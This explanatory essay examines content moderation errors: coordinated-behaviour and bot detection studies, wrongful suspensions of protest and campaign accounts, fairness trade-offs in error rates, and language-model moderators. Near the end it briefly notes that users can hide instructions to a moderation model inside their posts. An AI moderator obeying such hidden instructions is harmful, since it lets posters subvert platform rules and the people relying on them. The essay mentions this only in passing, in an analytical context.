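Platforms should still remove some content. In 2017 Myanmar's military used Facebook to dehumanise the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and incite violence against them. Facebook removed hundreds of pages and accounts in 2018 but preserved the material, and in August 2020 it gave data to United Nations investigators. The removals limited further incitement, and prosecutors could still use the copies as evidence against those responsible.

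Human Rights Watch (2020) therefore calls for an independent archive of removed material. One precedent is an American rule that requires platforms to take down child abuse images, keep them for 90 days and send copies to a national centre, which may store them indefinitely. An archive would preserve evidence even when a policy rightly forbids public display, but it would not help witnesses who want the public to see a video right away.

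### YouTube's offer to banned creators

People who lose an account under a misinformation rule may not see the decision corrected until years after the rule ends. YouTube dropped its ban on false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections in 2023 and its separate Covid-19 rules in 2024, according to Cheddar. On 23 September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, offered all creators banned for repeatedly breaking those rules "an opportunity" to rejoin, Malay Mail (2025) reports.

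The offer was narrower in practice. YouTube's pilot programme let some banned creators request a new channel, without their old videos or subscribers. They may re-upload old videos that meet the current rules. YouTube decides case by case, and creators must wait at least a year after a ban before applying. A successful appeal restores the original channel, and YouTube considers whether the rule has since been retired. But creators can appeal only within a year of the ban, so anyone banned in 2021 had lost that chance long before YouTube dropped the rules. In February 2026 sixteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Alphabet that some creators were reportedly still suffering from the old bans, according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Press Alphabet on YouTube Moderation Practices*.

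Alphabet's lawyers also conceded part of the argument against using agreement with officials as the test of truth. They wrote that relying on health authorities was well-intentioned but should never come "at the expense of public debate", as quoted in The Carl Jackson Show's *Google says Biden admin 'pressed' it to censor some COVID-19 content*. They said the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove Covid-19 posts that broke none of its rules. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, replied that testimony from YouTube's own employees contradicted this account of government pressure.

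YouTube changed its view of which false claims justify a permanent ban, but readmitting the banned creators did not mean that they had been right. The claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election were false when YouTube removed them and are still false. Banned creators can open new channels on the same terms whether their claims were wrong or later proved true.

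## How is genuine collective action mistaken for coordinated manipulation?

While misinformation rules check whether a claim is false, other filters look for groups of accounts that act together. Platforms use these filters because a government that wants to appear popular can run hundreds of fake accounts without any single post breaking a rule, so checking posts one at a time would miss the operation. But protesters and strikers also act together, and could achieve little if they didn't.

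Meta wants to stop what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza et al., 2024) traces the term to July 2018. Facebook, as Meta was then called, soon defined it as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In 2019 it added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Both definitions require deception as well as coordination. Software can measure coordination from public posts, but the posts often don't show who is behind an account.

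Genuine groups can also do harm. In 2021 Facebook added a rule on "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its policies and hurt people. Proof that an account belongs to a real person therefore shows that the account is authentic, but not always that its activity is allowed.

### How software links accounts

Analysts usually draw a network of accounts and link any two that do the same thing at nearly the same time, such as posting the same text, sharing the same web address or using the same hashtag. The timing matters because thousands of strangers may use a popular hashtag on the same day, but any two of them are much less likely to use it within the same minute.

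Software then searches the network for dense clusters, in which most accounts are linked to most of the others. Analysts may also give each account an automation score, which estimates the likelihood that a program runs it. High posting rates and very regular timing tend to raise the score.

Suppose a town council is about to vote on selling a library. Five residents agree in a group chat to post "Save Elm Street Library" at six o'clock. An employee of a public relations firm, hired by a developer who wants the site, poses as five local parents and posts "Sell Elm Street, build homes" from five accounts in the same minute. Moderation software links any two accounts that post the same text within a minute of each other, so it links all ten possible pairs of accounts in each group.

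| | Residents | Developer's accounts | Is it in the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Time between first and last post | 43 seconds | 47 seconds | Yes |
| Links, out of 10 possible | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| People behind the accounts | 5 | 1 | No |
| Who they claim to be | Themselves | Five local parents | No |
| Payment | None | From the developer | No |

The two clusters have the same pattern of links, so any rule that flags one by its links will also flag the other. The developer's accounts are inauthentic because one person is pretending to be five. Adding payment data to the graph would not settle which cluster is inauthentic, since a union can pay an organiser who posts openly under their own name.

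An automation score could make the result worse. If the residents used a scheduling tool to post at exactly six while the employee typed every message by hand, the residents would look more like bots. Platforms have private information that could help, such as the devices people log in from. Five accounts on one phone would be good evidence against the developer, but a shared internet address would be weaker evidence, because residents using the library's wifi would share one too.

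### A classifier meets Congress and Parliament

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor tested whether a classifier could tell influence campaigns from legitimate communities by their networks. They used ten campaigns that Twitter had exposed and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of accounts.

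For each group, they built six networks, one for each type of shared action. Every type except direct retweets within the group had a one-minute limit. They described each network with seven statistics, such as the number of accounts and the size of the largest connected cluster. They trained the classifier on 60 days of these 42 numbers and then used it to classify new activity. This table gives the results for one week of activity at a time.

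| Groups in the test | Approximate share that were campaigns | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1 in 4 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Seen in training | 1 in 10 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| New | 1 in 4 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New | 1 in 10 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

The classifier did very well on groups it had already seen and poorly on new ones. The harder test used new campaigns as well as new legitimate communities, so unfamiliar communities were only part of the difficulty. But Vargas and colleagues identify false positives as the biggest problem. The precision figures of 60 and 28 per cent both imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of legitimate activity, or somewhat more, so precision fell mostly because campaigns made up a smaller share of the groups. If only one group in a hundred were a campaign and the error rates stayed about the same, around 4 per cent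 of the flags would be correct.

This test also flags whole communities. If a platform suspended everyone in a flagged group, one error would silence all 527 accounts in the congressional group.

Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the classifier most consistently misjudged legitimate groups. Three coincided with public events. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and, later that month, to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity and no obvious cause for the errors. Most errors fell outside the days that the classifier repeatedly got wrong, so big events explain only some of them.

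Vargas and colleagues included no protest movements among the legitimate groups they tested. They expect political activists to behave much like the politicians in their test, which seems reasonable, but the results may depend on how a movement spreads its message. In the model they examined most closely, large retweet networks indicated legitimate activity, while large numbers of accounts posting the same text or link indicated manipulation. The model might therefore pass a movement whose supporters retweet its leaders but flag one that gives everybody a message to copy and paste, as many campaigns do.

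The classifier's designers conclude that it needs improvement before a platform deploys it. They built it to give human analysts evidence, not to suspend anyone. It used only network statistics, so its error rates don't show how often a platform that also has login records and investigators would be wrong.

### The most coordinated groups in an election

Activists appear in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, for which Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) collected 11 million tweets and compared the 10,782 accounts that retweeted the most. They rated two accounts as more coordinated the more posts both had retweeted, and gave unpopular posts more weight.

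The most coordinated groups were small. They included campaigners against the loan charge (a tax aimed at an avoidance scheme) and accounts attacking the Labour Party over allegations of antisemitism. Most of the loan-charge campaigners stayed linked to one another when the researchers kept only the strongest tenth of links in the network. Another small group, which campaigned for women who had lost out when the state pension age rose, had a tightly connected core. The large Labour and Conservative communities consisted mostly of loosely coordinated users around a more coordinated centre.

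The method may explain part of this. Giving unpopular posts more weight makes sense because two strangers are unlikely to share the same obscure tweet by chance. But people who care about an obscure tax will share the same obscure tweets about it, so a small cause can get a high coordination score because few other people are interested.

The choice of cut-off also affected some groups more than others. With a strict cut-off of 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, only six links remained in the network. Lowering the cut-off added many Conservative accounts but far fewer Labour supporters or pension campaigners. An engineer who lowered it just to catch more campaigns would unintentionally have subjected Conservative supporters to more scrutiny.

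Nizzoli and colleagues then checked whether the coordinated accounts looked automated, using scores from Botometer, a popular bot detector. They found almost no relationship between coordination and bot scores, although the loan-charge group had higher scores overall. Bot scores therefore can't reliably separate genuine coordination from deceptive coordination. Among the pension campaigners, Twitter had suspended a smaller share of the more coordinated accounts, which the researchers read as a possible sign of a genuine grassroots campaign. This is only a hint, because it assumes Twitter's suspensions were correct.

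The researchers inferred what each group was from its hashtags and did not establish who ran the accounts. They say their method cannot distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination. The study is good evidence that activists can top a coordination ranking, but it doesn't show how many of them a platform would wrongly suspend.

### Bot scores and changes in behaviour

Bot detection also has a false positive problem. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026), bots can now write natural language and build convincing social networks, so simple signals such as posting rates and follower counts have become unreliable.

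More elaborate detectors perform well in tests. On a collection of 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the fourth version of Botometer detected 91 per cent of the bots, and 93 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots. But if only one account in twenty were a bot, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

Ariyarathne and colleagues propose tracking how an account's behaviour changes over time. They write its activity as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. They cut the string into segments, for instance wherever the user was inactive for over an hour, and measure how much the segments differ. People's behaviour tended to change moderately. Some bots barely changed, while others changed drastically, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence campaign changed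 in similar ways.

The method was slightly worse than Botometer at finding bots, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.92, though it used 20 measurements per account and Botometer uses more than 1,000. It was better at finding coordinated accounts, with an average F1 of 0.88 across 32 influence campaigns, compared with 0.76 for a method based on the timing of posts, 0.56 for one based on shared hashtags and 0.53 for one based on shared retweets.

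Some of the older methods' scores are worse than they look. Each test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so flagging every account would give a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The hashtag method's F1 was exactly 0.67 on nine of the 32 campaigns. The shared-retweet method worked nearly perfectly on a few campaigns and failed completely on others, so a platform that had tested it on only one campaign could have badly misjudged it.

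The new method had a precision of 89 per cent in these balanced tests, but its precision would fall below 8 per cent if only one account in a hundred belonged to a campaign. The tests also don't show how the method would treat protesters. The ordinary accounts had discussed the same topics as the campaigns during the same periods, which made the test fairer than using random accounts, but they were not an organised group. Ariyarathne and colleagues give an account that suddenly becomes very active after a long dormant period as an example of a suspicious change. A student who joins a protest movement after ignoring an account for two years would fit that description, and so would many of the student's friends at the same time.

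### A real protest on an inauthentic page

In the summer of 2018, activists in Washington were organising a protest against a white nationalist rally planned for 12 August, the anniversary of the deadly Charlottesville rally. Facebook deleted their event page, "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", as one of 32 pages and accounts it removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page* reports that about 2,600 users had expressed interest and more than 600 had said they would attend.

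Facebook had a serious reason. It said inauthentic administrators ran "Resisters", the page that had created the event. They had persuaded the administrators of five legitimate pages to co-host the event and "unwittingly" help build interest in it. Facebook also found that an account belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had been an administrator of "Resisters" for only seven minutes. It did not attribute the operation to any country, as a correction by EFF (2018) notes. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, which was working with Facebook, thought the removed accounts were meant to build an audience online and move it to events such as protests.

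The organisers disputed that this made the event fake. One of them, April Goggans of Black Lives Matter DC, said planning had begun before the page existed. Andrew Batcher, of another local coalition, said local organisers had written everything on it. Goggans feared people would now believe a Russian bot was behind the protest and described spending 18 hours "having to prove we exist".

Facebook may well have been right about "Resisters" and still wrong to delete the event. Its public explanation suggests that staff deleted it under the company's policy on inauthentic behaviour, not that software made an error. They knew that legitimate groups were involved, since they contacted the administrators of the five other pages, but they did so only when they were already removing the event. According to EFF, the organisers had no chance to present evidence beforehand.

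Facebook had used a milder remedy before. In 2010 it removed "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian page whose administrator was using a false name, then restored it once another administrator stepped in. The page later called for the protests of 25 January 2011, at the start of the uprising that toppled Hosni Mubarak. Handing the Washington event to one of the local groups would likewise have removed the inauthentic administrators and kept the audience. Deletion also means that hostile operators could get a genuine protest removed just by joining in.

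In December 2025 Meta said it was revising its rules on inauthentic behaviour to help "uninvolved authentic communities, Pages, and Groups" stay on its services when an operation targets, manages or co-opts them. This addresses the kind of mistake Facebook made in 2018. Much depends on how Meta interprets "uninvolved", since the Washington organisers had worked closely with an inauthentic page without knowing it was inauthentic. The revision also covers only cases where a real operation has exploited a real group, so it would not help a group when no operation exists and a detection system has made a mistake.

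### Twitter and the Tiananmen anniversary

Twitter appears to have made this kind of mistake in 2019, when it suspended a number of accounts that criticised Chinese government policy days before the thirtieth anniversary of China's violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Galbraith reports in *Twitter apologises for blocked China accounts ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* that the company apologised after an outcry in which US senator Marco Rubio accused it of becoming a Chinese government censor.

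Twitter said the suspensions were part of a routine action against "platform manipulation" and that the Chinese authorities had not reported the accounts en masse. It said such actions sometimes "catch false positives or we make errors". That wording could cover mistakes by software, staff or both. Twitter did not say how many of the suspensions were wrong.

Twitter was trying to counter a real threat. The campaigns in the Vargas study include a Chinese one aimed at Hong Kong, with about 23,750 accounts, which Twitter made public in 2020. But an anniversary naturally prompts a government's critics to post about the same subject at the same time. Twitter did not say that this contributed to the suspensions, but if it did, the critics were most likely to trigger the filter in the week when they most wanted to be heard.

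### The No Kings suspension

Instagram suspended the No Kings Coalition's account on 17 October 2026, as the coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. The account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. New York time. According to the coalition's letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, people could see the account again at 3:03 p.m., but its administrators could not use it until 5:41 p.m. (5:33 p.m. according to Business Standard). The coalition therefore lost control of the account for about four hours.

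Meta first said that evening that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered its automated systems. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the coalition replied that it had posted only "a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours. The next day Meta said instead that its security systems had detected a Claude tool (software built on Anthropic's AI model) reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at about four times the normal rate. It said this resembled bot traffic.

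Meta did not say which tool it was, who was running it or why. If the second explanation is right, the system correctly detected that software was reading posts but wrongly suspended the account for it. Someone tracking thousands of events might well use an AI tool to read posts about them, and the number of posts would rise sharply on the day of the events. This would make the case a failure of bot detection, because neither explanation included an accusation that the account had worked with others to deceive anyone.

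According to Meta, an automated system suspended the page by mistake and another automated process restored it about an hour later. But people had to decide that a burst of rapid reading could lead to suspension without human review. The No Kings Coalition (2026) disputes part of this, saying Meta restored the page "only after intense public backlash". It also asked why posts with the hashtag #NoKings had stopped appearing on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, which the suspension of a single account would not explain.

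Some critics suspect a political motive. Legum lists the case among several errors affecting critics of Donald Trump, along with a dispute over Meta's treatment of Brazil's presidential candidates. In September 2026, for example, Instagram suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta said the suspensions were a mistake. Legum also notes that in 2025 Meta took down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents at the request of the US Justice Department.

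The Justice Department's request shows that government pressure is possible, but it is not evidence of what happened on 17 October. A list of only one side's accounts also can't show whether Meta's systems make the same mistakes about the other side. According to *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, five Democratic senators asked Meta whether a person or an automated process had removed the account, and requested records of any discussions with the Trump administration about the protests. IANS notes that their letter does not establish that the administration directed the shutdown.

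Meta's change of explanation is a better reason for doubt. Although the company has the logs, its first public account of what set off its system was wrong or at least incomplete. The coalition asked Meta to release the logs, which could show what triggered the suspension and whether Meta could have limited how fast the tool read instead of suspending the account.

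## Do unequal error rates show that a filter is biased?

People who accuse a platform of political bias, as some did after the No Kings suspension, often start by counting the posts or accounts it has restricted on each side. That count is easy to confuse with each group's false positive rate, which is the share of its acceptable posts that the filter flags. It is also easy to confuse with the share of flags on each group's posts that are mistakes.

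A hypothetical football forum bans abuse. Rovers supporters post 10,000 messages in total, and so do City supporters. Ten per cent of the Rovers messages are abusive, compared with 2 per cent of the City messages. For each group, the filter catches 90 per cent of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the acceptable ones.

| | Rovers | City |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 1,000 | 200 |
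| Correct flags | 900 | 180 |
| Wrongful flags | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 990 | 278 |
| Share of acceptable messages flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 9% | 35% |

The filter has the same error rates for both clubs, but supporters of each have an accurate complaint. It flags Rovers supporters 3.6 times as often as City supporters, and more than a third of its flags on City messages are mistakes. The differences between the clubs come entirely from the base rates.

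The same figures can also hide a real bias. If the filter wrongly flagged 4 per cent of City's acceptable messages instead of 1 per cent, City would have 572 flags, still far fewer than Rovers. If it instead wrongly flagged 2 per cent of Rovers' acceptable messages and 1 per cent of City's, about 17 per cent of the flags on Rovers messages would be mistakes, compared with 35 per cent for City. City would seem to have the stronger complaint, even though the filter was twice as likely to flag an acceptable message from a Rovers supporter.

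### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

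Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. With b for the base rate and d for the detection rate, the earlier formula for precision becomes:

false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × d

If two groups have different base rates but a filter has the same precision and detection rate for both, its false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a filter that never wrongly flags anything. Base rates differed in the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years.

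The forum could try to make its flags equally precise for both clubs, but each way of doing so has a cost:

- It could reduce the wrongful flags on City messages from 98 to 18 while still catching 90 per cent of City's abuse. That would take a much better filter.
- It could make the filter worse for Rovers, raising the wrongful flags on their messages from 90 to 490.
- It could keep both false positive rates at 1 per cent and catch only about 165 of Rovers' 1,000 abusive messages.

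Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the best choice, and that setting different thresholds for different groups is one way to equalise the error rates. If COMPAS had kept precision equal across groups and lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would have missed about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores a filter assigns before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means that if the filter gives a set of messages a score of 0.7, about 70 per cent of them should be abusive, whichever club they come from. The second is that acceptable messages should have the same average score in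 both groups, and the third is that abusive messages should too. All three can hold exactly only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The result applies however the scores are produced, so a forum could not avoid it by replacing its filter with human reviewers.

These theorems show that some inequality is unavoidable, but they don't justify every gap. Better training data can shrink some gaps, as Dixon's team showed with identity terms. Chouldechova found that adjusting for age, sex, the number of previous offences and the seriousness of the charge narrowed the COMPAS gap but did not eliminate it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

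The theorems also assume that the record of who did wrong is correct. Chouldechova warns that the data include only the offences that came to light, and American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates will be misleading. Likewise, if labellers mistake a dialect for abuse, its speakers will seem to have a high base rate of abuse.

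### Whose posts do platforms remove?

Outsiders rarely have the figures to fill in a table like the one for the football forum. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues instead surveyed 909 Americans in autumn 2020 for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked whether a social media site had taken down the person's content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited extra conservatives and extra people from racial and sexual minorities.

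| Group and comparison group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people / cisgender people | 46% / 26% | 19% / 10% |
| Conservatives / moderates | 34% / 25% | 21% / 10% |
| Black people / white people | No significant difference | 16% / 10% |

All three groups reported losing accounts more often, but Black participants did not report losing significantly more content. The figures for conservatives exclude the 29 people who called themselves very conservative, a group too small for a reliable comparison.

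In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people what the sites had removed, and analysed answers from 207 people who belonged to at least one of the three groups. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives described losing posts that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about Covid-19. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants had lost material that was removed as "adult" but seemed to follow the site's rules, including a selfie on Tumblr in which the person had covered their chest with tape. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that followed them or fell into a grey area.

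This is useful evidence that similar removal rates can have very different causes, but it does not measure false positive rates. The researchers did not count how many posts each person had written, and someone who posts more often has more chances to lose one. The figures also exclude people who accepted a removal as fair. The researchers judged the posts from participants' descriptions, without seeing them. They acknowledge that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. In most cases it is unclear whether software or a reviewer was responsible, and participants attributed about 23 per cent of content removals to volunteer moderators or administrators.

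Some of the disputes are about the written policy rather than the filter. Facebook removed one participant's post that said "Men are trash", which was about being sexually assaulted. If the policy forbids insults against any sex, the filter applied it correctly. Haimson and colleagues argue that criticism of a dominant group is different from an attack on a marginalised one.

They also cite a press report about research inside Facebook in 2019. Under proposed new rules, Instagram's automated system would have been 50 per cent more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users' accounts. That figure alone does not show how many of the disabled accounts had broken a rule. Managers reportedly stopped the research instead of finding out, then introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

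### Neutral rules and political sides

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of Twitter suspensions after the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the users who shared the Trump hashtag and 4.5 per cent of those who shared the Biden hashtag.

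The researchers then looked at which news sites the users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of liberal bias, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The gap remained even when only Republicans rated the sites, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where David Rand, one of the researchers, works.

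A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, just as the forum's filter flagged more Rovers messages. But the researchers did not show that Twitter's rules were neutral in practice. Sharing a link to an unreliable site does not necessarily break the rules, and ratings of 60 sites do not show whether any particular suspension was correct. The suspension figures correspond to the "all flags" row in the football table, and the links roughly indicate the base rates, but the study does not measure wrongful suspensions. Mosleh says that the study cannot rule out bias and shows only that unequal suspensions do not prove it. The users were also unusually political, so the results may not apply to American conservatives and liberals in general.

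In a later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of ratings of whole news sites. Community Notes lets users of X add corrections to posts, and a note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, contributors proposed 218,382 notes on English-language posts by people the researchers classified as Republicans or Democrats. Raters found 19,569 of these notes helpful. Of those, 13,658 were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference, since a random sample of posts contained more from Democrats.

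Raters approved 10.4 per cent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.8 per cent of those on Democrats' posts. This difference cannot prove that contributors treated both sides alike. If they had merely been picking on Republicans, one might expect more of the notes on Republicans' posts to fail, but the second biased filter in the football example was harder on Rovers, and still a smaller share of its flags on them were mistakes.

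Requiring agreement across political lines guards better against one-sided judgment, although it may leave out misleading posts on which the two sides disagree. Contributors also choose which posts to examine, so the notes are not a random sample. And they use notes to label posts as misleading, not to determine whether the posts broke a rule. Still, when judges with different politics reach similar results, liberal bias among fact-checkers is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap.

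### Lula, Bolsonaro and Meta

In October 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, with a runoff due on 25 October. According to O Dia's *Campanha de Lula acusa Meta de tentativa de interferência nas eleições* (2026), paid promotion of posts had been unavailable on Lula's profile for several days. On 10 October his campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court and accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that it also accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The campaign also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!"

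The court gave Meta 48 hours to respond. Richter (2026), in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, reports that Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze asked whether Meta had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in certain places. Bellizze noted that the alleged events took place in an environment that only Meta controls.

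On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. The next day Meta acknowledged faults involving Lula's accounts but denied favouring Bolsonaro or interfering in the election, according to Abrão (2026) in *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições*. Gomes (2026), in *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições*, adds that Meta said it had corrected the problems, and that other faults had affected Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

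The court found Meta's first response insufficient. On 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate, which was hard to do after Meta had admitted faults. Wallace reports that Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Electoral prosecutors replied that Meta had still not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit on 21 October. Lula won the runoff with 51.8 per cent of the valid votes. As of 3 November, the electoral court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

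The electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. But a software fault can easily affect one account and miss another, so a difference between only two candidates is poor evidence of a political motive. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo had reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. That is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it. Even if the cause was technical, a campaign that cannot advertise shortly before a runoff loses voters' attention.

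What "equal treatment" requires is also unclear. Suppose one campaign publishes 1,000 acceptable posts and Meta wrongly restricts 20, while the other publishes 100 and Meta wrongly restricts two. The false positive rate is 2 per cent for both, but the first campaign can cite ten times as many mistakes. If ordered to equalise the number of restrictions, Meta would have to treat the two campaigns' posts differently.

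### A Senate candidate's page in Florida

On the evening of 27 October, a week before the US midterm elections, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", a page that Angie Nixon's campaign used to reach Latino voters. Nixon was the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Florida. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the campaign was posting from a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community, when the page disappeared. Nixon demanded that Meta restore the page and explain why it was removed.

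Instagram said that the account, or activity on it, broke its rules on "account integrity", and gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the election. The page was back by early the next morning, and McMorris (2026), in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*, also describes the suspension as brief. According to Wallace, Meta had said by 3 November that automation wrongly took the page down.

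Meta admitted that its automated system made this suspension in error under the company's own rules. But one case cannot show whether Democratic candidates are more likely to face such errors than Republican ones.

### What data would settle these disputes?

For Florida, the most useful figures would be how many accounts each party's candidates had, how many of those accounts Meta suspended during the campaign, and how many of the suspensions were mistakes. The logs for Nixon's page could show which signal triggered the suspension and whether other accounts with the same signal stayed up.

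The Brazilian court would need a list of every restriction on both campaigns, including limits on advertising and recommendations, with the cause and duration of each. It would also need to know how much each campaign had published. People chosen by both sides could then judge a random sample of restricted and unrestricted posts, with the candidates' names hidden where possible. If they judged only restricted posts, they could estimate how often Meta's restrictions were mistaken, but not the false positive rate or how many violations Meta had missed.

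Two campaigns might not provide enough posts. An auditor would need about 2,300 acceptable posts from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1 and 2 per cent at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. Including the accounts of allied candidates would add posts, but would answer a broader question than whether Meta had wronged Lula.

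The complaint about translation is much easier to test, because anyone with access to the tool can put both candidates' names into the same sentences. If "Lula futuro presidiário" also becomes "Lula future president", the software is probably confusing two similar words. If the mistake happens only with Bolsonaro's name, the name is affecting the translation. Even then, the software might have learned the association from its training data, so the court would need records of changes to the system and the staff's messages about them to find out whether anyone intended it.

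## Do language-model moderators make fewer of these mistakes?

Meta blamed the errors in Brazil and Florida on its software. In the same months, the company was shifting more of its moderation to large language models, which it says make fewer mistakes than the human reviewers they replace.

### From a written rule to a verdict

Unlike an older classifier, a language model can read the platform's written policy. In an approach engineers call "policy as prompt", the platform puts the policy and the post into a single prompt and asks for a decision. The model often includes a short explanation and the rule it relied on.

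For the nurse who quoted a patient's remark about immigrants, a language model's prompt might contain a ban on attacking protected groups, an exception for people who quote such attacks to condemn them, and the nurse's post. If the platform later decides to exempt reclaimed slurs too, it can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining. If the platform also includes an account's profile or the post it is replying to, that could help the model recognise the parody of the town's founder.

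Even a long policy leaves a lot to interpretation. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. One Bluesky label covers crude or disrespectful remarks "without constructive purpose", so the model must decide whether a protester who swears at a minister has such a purpose. One model labelled an obscene remark about Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while another, given the same policy, labelled it as merely rude.

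The wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy varied between prompts that contained similar information in a different structure or style. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes to a policy can alter decisions on the same post. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were acceptable, it also became more lenient towards derogatory ones.

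The platform doesn't fully control the prompt, either. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the model maker's own instructions take priority over the platform's. People can also hide instructions to the model in their posts.

### Meta's evidence

Meta said in May 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Meta was also using the models to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This second use can't cause wrongful removals, though it can let violations through.

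Meta (2026) announced a much larger role for the models in March. It said that in early tests they had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. Its other examples concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, and none concerned satire, dialect or political speech. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models are supposed to understand satire better than older classifiers, but gives no figures.

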